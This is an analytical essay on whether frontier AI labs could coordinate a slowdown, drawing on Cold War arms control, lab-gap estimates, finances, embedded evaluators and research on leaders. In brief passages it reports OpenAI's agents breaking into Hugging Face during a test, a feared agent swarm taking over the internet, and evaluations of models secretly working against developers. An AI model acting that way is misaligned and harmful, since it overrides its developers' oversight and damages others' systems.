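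The two superpowers could limit their own long-range missiles without other countries signing, because they owned nearly all of them. In the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them, while Britain, France and China had roughly 1,000. Catching up would have taken another country many years and a great deal of money. The number of parties a pacing agreement needs likewise depends on how close outside developers are to those inside it and how fast they could catch up.

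### Counting the labs

Five American companies are at or near the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. None has had a secure lead. On an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many capability tests, Google DeepMind took the record from OpenAI on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI regained it 16 days later. More recently, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led public models on a different index with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were in between.

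A looser definition of the frontier makes the list longer. Microsoft develops models too, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, joined the calls for regulation at the end of November. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) names four Chinese developers whose models have challenged American ones: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Adding Microsoft and those four to the original five makes ten companies and forty-five pairs. Amodei writes that "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI.

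Chinese companies have stayed close behind American ones. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Barry calculates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that in cybersecurity the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind.

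These estimates depend heavily on method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that labs release models at intervals and that two models seldom have exactly the same score. The answer changes depending on whether an analyst compares a lagging model with the next frontier model above it, compares it with the one below it, or fits trend lines to both groups. In Epoch's open-weight figures, for example, the average gap was four months and eight points, but at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, eight points take nearly seven months.

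The choice of test matters even more. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a much larger gap in hacking ability. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for top American models. A pacing agreement is mostly about dangerous capabilities, so the hacking test is probably the better guide to who has to join.

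Public rankings also leave out models that labs have not released publicly. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to its estimate of the American lead to account for unreleased models.

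### Who can be left out?

Let g be an outsider's gap in months. Let s be the speed of the labs in the agreement and v the outsider's speed, each as a fraction of the frontier's normal speed. If v is greater than s, the outsider draws level after

g / (v − s) months.

The table assumes that the outsider progresses at the frontier's normal speed (v = 1). It also shows how much of the lead would remain if the members lost three months of progress, the most they should lose from a single 90-day wait.

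| Developer left out | Gap | Draws level if members halve their speed | Lead left after losing three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American rival, taking "a few months" as three | 3 months | 6 months | None |
| The best open-weight developer, on Epoch AI's average | 4 months | 8 months | 1 month |
| A Chinese developer, on Epoch AI's average | 7 months | 14 months | 4 months |
| A Chinese developer at the top of Amodei's range | 12 months | 24 months | 9 months |

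On these figures, even a short agreement would need every American frontier lab. Those labs could leave out the Chinese developers for one or two waits, but a third wait would use up their average lead of seven months.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs would not keep going at full speed if American labs slowed down, because they would have less to copy. Trailing the Americans lets them save money by using methods that someone else has already proved. It also lets them use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. With v at 0.75 and s at 0.5, the average Chinese developer would need 28 months to catch up instead of 14.

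ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need a deal with China to regulate its own labs. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. But the estimate of how much distillation contributes is based on little evidence, and Chinese labs may find ways around the new defences against it. They could also speed up if AI began to do more of their research. Still, the argument makes a purely American agreement look more workable than the raw gap does, at least for a year or two.

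A developer that is too far behind to win can still cause harm. If a downloadable model becomes good enough to attack power grids, it doesn't matter much that a safer model reached that level seven months earlier. An agreement that leaves out open-weight developers can keep its members from falling behind while they work on safeguards for their own models, but it cannot stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

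### Is five a small number?

Five people are few enough to negotiate in person, and most of the American lab chiefs have dealt with each other for years. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Those endorsements could support the researcher Katja Grace's view that coordination is easier than people in AI tend to assume.

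But only three of the five principals had taken part, because Zuckerberg was not among the four men who spoke and Hassabis, who did speak, no longer ran Google DeepMind. The three had also endorsed a direction without accepting any limit. When several labs made similar appeals on 30 November, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted that eleven weeks had passed with no new laws and no real enforcement.

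Experiments with small markets suggest that cooperation is much harder among five parties than between two. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, had participants play companies that repeatedly chose how much to produce and could not talk to each other. Pairs sometimes jointly limited output, but groups of four or five did not. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, let participants talk in a similar experiment about prices. Talking raised profits in groups of every size and helped medium-sized groups most. Participants kept cooperating after they could no longer talk.

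The stakes in a laboratory experiment are tiny, and participants could see every price, whereas the head of an AI lab cannot see rivals' training runs. But the results suggest that direct contact could matter more among five lab heads than between two leaders, who can sometimes coordinate without it. However, antitrust law punishes the kind of conversations that helped in the experiment.

A government can reduce the number of relationships an agreement depends on by dealing with each company separately. Six companies signed the White House accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. There are fifteen pairs among them, but only six relationships with the administration. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards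 for internal controls by the end of January. The accord is voluntary and does not limit any company's pace. If it did, Altman would need to know whether the White House would hold Musk to the terms, and his opinion of Musk would matter less.

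## How does commercial rivalry differ from superpower rivalry?

Several companies that signed the White House accord also do business with one another. Google owns part of Anthropic, and both Google and Musk's SpaceX rent computers to it. The United States and the Soviet Union had no comparable ties. In 1979, a good year for trade between them, American exports to the Soviet Union were about $3.6 billion, roughly 2 per cent of all American exports, and much of that was grain. The following January, Carter cancelled most of the outstanding grain sales to punish the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan. Few people moved between the two countries either, because Moscow strictly limited emigration.

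The superpowers also had more to lose by misjudging each other. A long-range missile could fly from one to the other in about half an hour, and a government that wrongly trusted its rival might not have survived. A lab that makes the same mistake loses customers, staff and perhaps its independence. It can estimate most of those losses in money, so it can take risks that a government could not.

This difference shrinks if the lab chiefs are right about the technology. A company that built superintelligence first might gain far more than a market, and its rivals might fear it as countries fear each other. One lab's mistake could also hurt all the others. During a security test in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, and he urged every frontier company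 to act as if the attack had happened to it. The superpowers also shared a danger, and in 1963 they set up a hotline to reduce the risk of an accidental war.

### Owning and supplying a rival

Fortune (2026) reported in June that, according to court documents, Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic and was contractually capped at 15 per cent. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) cites the final prospectus for a stake of 13.4 per cent when Anthropic listed its shares in November. Google had invested about $23 billion before the listing and bought about $10 billion of new shares alongside it.

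Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $114.5 billion on Google's computing power through 2033, whether or not it uses all of it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's Claude to their cloud customers, although each also builds or sells competing models. The three companies handled 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. In 2025 they kept roughly 16 cents of every dollar from these sales, according to an estimate in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). So when a customer chooses Claude over Google's Gemini, Google may still receive payment for computing power, a sales fee and a share of the profit.

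Musk's company has a simpler tie to Anthropic. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that it rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side can cancel, Cape Fear Advisors report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic named the sites as Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in an announcement reproduced by GIC, one of its investors. Musk's company built both sites to develop Grok, its rival to Claude.

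These contracts could make it easier to punish one lab for cheating without hurting everyone else. If SpaceXAI broke a pacing agreement, Anthropic could cancel a contract worth $15 billion a year. But Anthropic needs the computers, and Musk could threaten to cancel first. Dependence can also cause quarrels. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud partners can see its prices and might favour their own models. Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914, so commercial ties do not guarantee good relations. But they do give the labs ways to reward and punish each other that the superpowers lacked.

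### Relative gains and market share

A deal can make both sides better off and still fail because one side gains more. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that states worry about such gaps because a partner might later use its larger gain against them. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the gap matters to it. With k = 1, V = 1 and W = 3, the result is −1, so the state refuses a deal that would have benefited it. Grieco expected k to be high between long-standing enemies.

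Duncan Snidal (1991) replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that this worry weakens as the number of states grows. In a simplified version of his argument, W becomes the average gain of all a player's rivals. Suppose two of five labs make the deal just described. The lab that gains 1 has four rivals. One gains 3 and the others gain nothing, so their average gain is 0.75. The lab's satisfaction is 1 − (0.75 − 1) = 1.25, so it accepts. Refusing would protect it against only one of its four rivals.

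Snidal's reply helps less when every lab signs the agreement. If all four rivals gained 3, the average would be 3 and the lab would refuse as before. A pacing agreement among all five labs therefore has to spread its benefits fairly evenly. A waiting period does this reasonably well, because every lab waits equally long and they stay in roughly the same order. A ceiling on capability, such as the thresholds OpenAI proposed, would stop the leading lab first while the others caught up, so the leader would have reason to prefer a waiting period.

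Market shares always add up to 100 per cent, so one lab's gain is another's loss, but rival labs' revenues can all grow at once. A lab whose share fell from 40 to 35 per cent while its market doubled would take in 75 per cent more money. As long as AI sales keep growing fast, the head of a lab can lose some ground to a rival and still do very well, whereas a Soviet general secretary comparing missile counts never could.

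Part-ownership also reduces concern about relative gains. With k = 1 and no stake, Google would refuse any deal that gave Anthropic more than twice Google's own gain. If Google receives a fraction s of Anthropic's gain through its shares, the limit rises to 2/(1 − 2s) times Google's own gain, or about 2.7 times when s = 0.134. The stake therefore makes Google slightly more willing to accept a deal that favours Anthropic, but not one that favours OpenAI.

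### What a delay costs

The financial cost of Anthropic's six-week delay is the easiest to estimate, because the company now publishes accounts. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The delay could grow if that work is unfinished by January, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

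Anthropic has not reported what the delay will cost. Pretraining comes months before release, so any lost sales would fall in 2027. The company's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). As a rough estimate, six weeks of revenue at that rate is about $9.3 billion. But Anthropic will go on selling its existing models, so it would lose only the sales the new one would have added.

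| Item | Amount | Reported or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Reported |
| Operating loss, January to September 2026 | $1.3 billion | Reported |
| Charge for the rising value of investors' convertible notes and similar instruments, January to June 2026 | $72.4 billion | Reported, but no cash left the company |
| Sales lost if the new model would have added 10 per cent | $0.9 billion | Estimated |
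| Sales lost if it would have added 50 per cent | $4.7 billion | Estimated |
| Six weeks' share of the $70.7 billion in commitments due within a year | $8.2 billion | Estimated; an upper limit on wasted capacity |

The revenue figure comes from Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) and the operating loss from TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026). The $72.4 billion charge accounts for most of the $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of the year. It arose because the company had become more valuable and has nothing to do with safety. The last row overstates the waste, since computers not pretraining a new model can serve customers or run smaller experiments.

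A company that had just raised about $117 billion could afford even the larger sales estimate. Ordinary competition can cost as much. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 140 per cent in the spring to 47 per cent in the summer, and Mowshowitz attributes some of the drop to unpopular Claude models and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. Every ten points of growth lost that quarter was worth about $1.2 billion.

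The cost of OpenAI's September pause is much harder to estimate. OpenAI called the competitive cost real, but its shares are not listed and outsiders have no audited quarterly accounts to check. Later in the autumn, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led one public ranking, ahead of OpenAI. The pause could explain that result, but the lead also changes routinely.

The delays are also small compared with the labs' pace. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and kept up the doubled pace for the rest of the year, it would still advance about 77 per cent more than the year before.

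### What a lone pause tells a rival

A pause is a signal about a lab's intentions only if a lab that wanted to race would be less likely to pause than one that wanted to slow down. Suppose Altman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic wants a joint slowdown and a 50 per cent chance that it wants to win. In the assurance game described earlier, he will slow down only if he thinks the chance that Anthropic wants a joint slowdown is at least two-thirds. Anthropic's delay raises his estimate to that level if a company that wanted a joint slowdown would be at least twice as likely to announce a delay as a company that wanted to win.

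Anthropic's six-week delay may be weak evidence that it is willing to slow down. The company used the time partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, from theft, which any company would want to do. The delay also came shortly after a successful share sale, and it supported a law that Amodei was proposing the same day. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI helped to build better AI. Amodei's proposed speed limits would restrict that plan, so his support for them may be better evidence than the delay. The evidence would be stronger still if he kept supporting them once Congress had a bill to vote on.

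A lone pause also doesn't show how a lab would behave under an agreement. Anthropic can restart whenever it likes, and it has not had to decide what to do about a rival that cheats. It also didn't have to concede anything to a competitor, as it would in a negotiation. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests suggests that unilateral restraint may do little to persuade a rival. He extended the halt several times, but the Reagan administration called it propaganda and kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

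A pause shows that a company can stop without its investors and staff revolting. That can reassure a rival who thinks the other company's head is sincere but doubts that he can do what he promises.

### Paying, licensing and merging

Companies can also pay a rival to wait. If a 90-day wait would cost one lab $1 billion and be worth $3 billion to the others, any payment between those figures would leave them all better off. In similar deals, owners of patented medicines have paid makers of cheaper copies to delay selling them, though such payments can break antitrust law. As the Cold War ended, the United States paid to reduce Moscow's arsenal. From 1991 it funded the dismantling of Soviet weapons, and in 1993 it agreed to buy 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian warheads to use as reactor fuel. By then Washington no longer feared that the money would pay for new missiles aimed at it. A lab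 that pays a competitor still has to worry that the competitor will spend the money on computers for its next model.

Licensing a rival's model would let a paused lab keep its customers and salespeople until its own model was ready. The lab could sell the rival's model under its own contracts, much as Google and Microsoft already sell Claude, and earn a fee that would replace only a fraction of its usual revenue.

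Two companies can end their rivalry by merging. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it approached Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about a merger, and he declined.

No Cold War leader made a promise comparable to the one in OpenAI's charter, which since 2018 has committed the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it under certain conditions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will build artificial general intelligence within two years. The clause still seems to be formally in effect, since Felstead's legal analysis treated it as current in 2026, but OpenAI has never publicly invoked it.

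The charter's clause on helping a safety-conscious rival would be hard to trigger even if everyone at OpenAI meant to honor it. OpenAI decides which projects are safety-conscious, and no rival can hold it to the charter. The leading labs are also close enough in progress that each can believe it will build AGI first. In November, Altman questioned whether OpenAI or Anthropic fully understood the other's safety practices, according to TheWrap. If he doesn't understand Anthropic's practices, he can't easily conclude that Anthropic qualifies for OpenAI's help.

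### What each side can see

Cold War leaders tended to agree to limits only on activities they could observe. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check for secret underground nuclear tests, but Kennedy wanted at least seven. They could not agree, so that summer's treaty left out underground tests and banned only those each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both countries then moved their testing underground, and the United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after the ban.

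A lab's public releases are similarly easy to observe, because anyone can buy access to a new model and test it. An agreement to delay releases would therefore need little inspection. But it would not cover what happens inside the company, including the use of unreleased models to build better ones, which worries Amodei most. Labs that limited only releases might keep competing out of sight, as the superpowers did.

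AI training is harder to observe than a missile silo. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the images can't show whether its chips are training a new model or serving paying customers. Companies that rent computers to a rival could notice unusual use, though they would see only part of the rival's work, and customers would object to the snooping. Staff who change employers carry some knowledge with them. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he believes that other labs then take more interest in those practices. Recruits spread information about ordinary practices this way, but they are less likely to reveal a secret training run, because confidentiality agreements cover it and someone who left last month may not know about it.

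Testing a rival's products directly can also help. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. The superpowers did something similar in 1988, when Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada and Americans then measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Each side learned how the other's equipment or models behaved, but neither exercise could rule out other activity elsewhere.

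### Embedded evaluators in December 2026

Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left its gates. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Embedded evaluators are the nearest equivalent in AI.

By December Anthropic had gone furthest. It gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three access tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

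OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms.

| Evaluator | Lab | Extent | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Models, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers |
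| METR | OpenAI | One large training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Embedded researchers | What happens inside models during training |

Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but says they fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-like access. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain staff. None of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the most serious gap for a pacing agreement. The external auditors that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI promised in the White House accord could have much less access than METR has at Anthropic.

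Evaluators' financial ties to AI labs complicate their independence. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. METR accepts no payment from labs but uses the access and free computing they provide. The American inspectors at Votkinsk, by contrast, worked for the rival government and had no reason to please the factory.

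Evaluators also face a conflict over what to reveal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some safety information because criminals could use it, or because details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would want those details. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimate of the company's acceleration. An evaluator could avoid this problem by confirming only that a lab had kept to an agreement, but then the other labs' chiefs would have to trust the evaluator.

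The science of evaluation is also weak. Researchers told NPR that results from one setting often fail to predict how a model will behave elsewhere (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). This is a serious problem for judging whether a model is safe, but less of a problem for checking a waiting period, because an evaluator only has to establish whether a lab used a particular model for a particular job.

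Evaluators are more likely to catch a cheat during a longer wait. Suppose a team has a 20 per cent chance each week of noticing forbidden use of a model, independent of other weeks. It would have a 36 per cent chance of catching a lab that cheated throughout Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, and about a 94 per cent chance if the wait and the cheating lasted 90 days. A short wait is easier for a chief to accept, but with evaluators of this quality he would be relying mostly on his rival's word.

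## How much do individual leaders matter, in states and in firms?

A lab chief who relies on a rival's word assumes that the rival decides what his organisation does. Historians have long disagreed about that assumption. Thomas Carlyle thought a few great men made history, while Tolstoy thought leaders had little influence over the events named after them. The question is hard to test because leaders rarely change at random. For example, American voters tend to re-elect presidents in good times, so a change of president may coincide with a change in economic growth without either causing the other.

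Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of these deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. They had enough data on 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000. For each one, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after.

Growth is erratic, so the two averages would differ somewhat even if leaders made no difference. If σ is the standard deviation of annual growth and T is the number of years in each average, chance alone would give the difference a variance of 2σ²/T. Let J be the actual variance divided by that figure. The effect on growth of a leader one standard deviation better than average is then

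θ = √[(J − 1) × σ² / T],

assuming that successive leaders are unrelated in quality. J was 1.312, σ was 0.06 and T was 5, which makes θ about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. A country that grows by 3.5 per cent a year doubles its income in 20 years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent.

Leaders' deaths did not raise or lower growth on average, because some countries lost good leaders and others lost bad ones. Nearly all of leaders' effect on growth came from autocracies. The estimated effect was 2.1 percentage points a year across 29 deaths of autocrats, while the 22 deaths in democracies had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in the nine cases without political parties and undetectable in the 15 cases with them.

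The Soviet Union is not in the sample, but it was an autocracy with a powerful party, and Brezhnev had to win over his Politburo before he could host Nixon. The study therefore gives little reason to expect a large leader effect in either superpower, although its groups are so small that a few unusual countries could change the result.

The main finding is also less secure than its size suggests, because on one of the two statistical tests, chance alone would produce a result this strong about 6 per cent of the time. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's contribution to growth separately and found few that were statistically significant. Leaders may matter, then, even though it is very hard to say which ones do.

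Economic growth is also very different from arms control. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict after leaders' deaths, though wars are too rare for their sample to rule one out. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), they compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, since luck often decides whether the leader survives. Killing an autocrat made a move to democracy about 13 percentage points more likely. They also found some evidence that killing a leader made small conflicts grow and large ones end sooner.

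### What a meeting can change

The political scientist Marcus Holmes argues in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) that meeting a counterpart at a summit changes what a leader believes about him. He draws on neuroscience to claim that people work out each other's intentions partly from expressions, gestures and tone of voice, which letters and diplomatic cables leave out. His historical cases include the end of the Cold War and German reunification.

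Holmes also discusses the obvious counterexample, Neville Chamberlain, who wrote to his sister after meeting Hitler in September 1938 that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. People also do poorly at detecting lies in laboratory studies. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about two hundred of these studies in 2006 and found that people distinguished lies from truth 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Those experiments mostly involved strangers and low stakes, so leaders who meet repeatedly may do better, but nobody has measured this.

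In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Nicholas Wheeler makes the more limited claim that trust between two leaders can help them recognise sincere conciliatory gestures, which enemies tend to interpret as tricks. One of his cases shows how little such trust can achieve. In February 1999 India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled by bus to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, and the two signed a declaration on reducing nuclear risks. By May, India had discovered that Pakistani soldiers had crossed into its territory near Kargil. How much Sharif knew about the operation is still disputed. Vajpayee may have judged him correctly, but Sharif did not control the army, whose chief, Pervez Musharraf, had planned the operation and overthrew him that October.

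In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and their intelligence services judged adversaries. Her cases were British views of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. Intelligence analysts paid most attention to the adversary's weapons, while leaders gave more weight to vivid personal impressions and to information that fitted what they already believed. A meeting could therefore change a lab chief's mind without convincing the people who analyse rivals for him. In the assurance game described earlier, a chief who left a meeting with a higher opinion of his rival might slow down, whether or not that opinion was justified.

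All three books rely on a small number of cases. Leaders are more likely to hold a summit when they already expect progress, so a record of successful summits partly reflects when they chose to meet. Bringing two leaders together can also do harm, as Carter found at Camp David when he had to keep Begin and Sadat apart.

### Reagan and Gorbachev

Both Holmes and Wheeler treat Reagan and Gorbachev as a central case. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire. At his fourth summit with Gorbachev, in Moscow in 1988, a reporter asked him about the phrase, and he said he had been talking about another time. At Reykjavik in October 1986 the two men discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but they parted without a deal because Gorbachev wanted to confine tests of Reagan's missile defences to the laboratory. They signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles 14 months later. Wheeler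 argues that they could recover from Reykjavik because each had come to believe that the other sincerely wanted to avoid nuclear war.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth gave a different explanation in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000/01). Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and defence took at least twice the share of output that it did in the United States. Western companies were spreading production and research across many countries, and the Soviet Union, shut out of those networks, was falling further behind in technology. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that these pressures would have pushed any Soviet leader to cut back, and pointed to conservative officials who accepted the need to do so. If they are right, Moscow would have made large concessions to whoever was US president.

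The missile treaty's terms support them. In November 1981, when Brezhnev was in power, Reagan had proposed eliminating the missiles. The final treaty was close to that proposal, so the change had come from the Soviet side.

Robert English replied in 2002 that economic decline does not determine how a government responds to it. The Soviet economy was already slowing in 1979, when the Politburo sent troops into Afghanistan, and a more cautious successor to Chernenko might have tolerated decline for another decade. English credited Gorbachev and the reformers around him with ideas that other Soviet leaders did not share. Brooks and Wohlforth could reply that decline was worse and harder to deny by 1985, but that is a better explanation of why Moscow wanted relief than of how much Gorbachev offered.

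English's argument is about Gorbachev, however, not his relationship with Reagan, and the evidence that the relationship mattered is weaker. Beth Fischer showed in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan had adopted a more conciliatory tone by January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. Gorbachev made his most important concession on the missiles in February 1987, after a summit that ended in deadlock.

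Reagan's departure is more informative, because Gorbachev stayed and the Soviet economy kept deteriorating. George H. W. Bush ordered a review of policy towards Moscow in early 1989, and arms talks stalled for several months. By the time he met Gorbachev at Malta that December, he had decided to work with him, and in July 1991 they signed a treaty cutting long-range weapons. Changing the president seems to have delayed progress by months without changing the direction of policy. The delay may have come from Bush's more sceptical advisers rather than from unfamiliarity with Gorbachev, whom he had already met several times as vice-president.

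Soviet decline probably explains why Moscow needed an agreement, and Gorbachev explains much of why it offered so much so soon. His friendship with Reagan explains less, but it made it easier for Reagan, an anti-communist, to accept favourable terms and defend them to his own party. This helped because many American conservatives opposed the treaty.

### Do chief executives matter?

Economists who study companies have far more data, but boards do not choose chief executives at random either. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed just over 500 senior managers across about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had worked for at least two of the companies, for at least three years each. If a manager bought many companies at his first employer and again at his second, they attributed the pattern to him. They first explained each company's behaviour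 using its permanent characteristics, its finances and the year, and then added the managers' identities.

| Decision or result | Variation explained without managers' identities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Capital investment | 91% | 96% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% |
| Ability to cover interest payments | 31% | 41% |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 72% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% |

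The average gain was a little over four percentage points. Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured a causal effect, because a board that has decided to buy other companies may hire someone known for doing so. Their method also cannot isolate the influence of a manager who has worked at only one company in the sample. Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since it was founded, so this kind of comparison could not separate his influence from the company's other characteristics.

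Twenty years later, Jarosiewicz and Ross raised a more damaging objection in *Revisiting managerial "style"* (2023). They repeated the analysis and mostly found weaker effects. When they randomly assigned managers in the data to companies where they had never worked, the results were generally about as strong as with the real careers. Much of the apparent effect of managers may therefore come from the statistical method.

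Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, studied what happened to companies when their chief executives went into hospital. This avoided the problem that companies do not hire chief executives at random. They matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8 per cent of its average. The effect was about half as large when another senior manager was ill. The effect of a chief executive's illness was particularly large in family firms and firms without boards. Poor company performance could itself make chief executives ill, so the researchers looked separately at illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and got similar results.

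This is probably the best causal evidence on companies, but it shows only that a firm does worse without its chief, not that a different chief would have run it differently. The companies were small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches. A frontier lab with thousands of staff could presumably cope better with a two-week absence.

A leader who has a large effect can also be a bad one. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) studied share prices after chief executives died and concluded that many had been reducing the value of their companies. Prices tended to rise after the deaths of older executives. These price changes also predicted later changes in operating performance, which suggests that investors had judged the executives fairly accurately.

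### Skill or luck?

Another group of studies estimates how much of the variation in companies' performance comes from the industry, the company, the year and the chief executive. *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) used 60 years of American data, covering more than 18,000 company-years, and found that the chief executive's share had risen substantially. In the University of Georgia's *The CEO effect*, Quigley put that share at about 25 per cent, up from between 6 and 8 per cent in the 1950s and 1960s. *Do CEOs matter in the long run?*, a paper on British executives, describes the same research as showing that the effect doubled, which is a smaller increase than Quigley's figures imply.

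The one-quarter figure is the chief executive's share of the variance in company performance, although the university's article describes it as a share of profit. If returns have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, their variance is 64. A quarter of that is 16, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 points. On those numbers, a chief executive one standard deviation better than average would add 4 points to the company's return.

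Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that such studies attribute chance differences in performance to chief executives. Suppose profits were entirely random and every chief executive stayed for five years. Their five-year averages would still differ, with one-fifth of the variance of single-year profits. A simple calculation would therefore attribute 20 per cent of the variance in performance to chief executives who had no influence. With ten-year tenures, the false effect would be 10 per cent.

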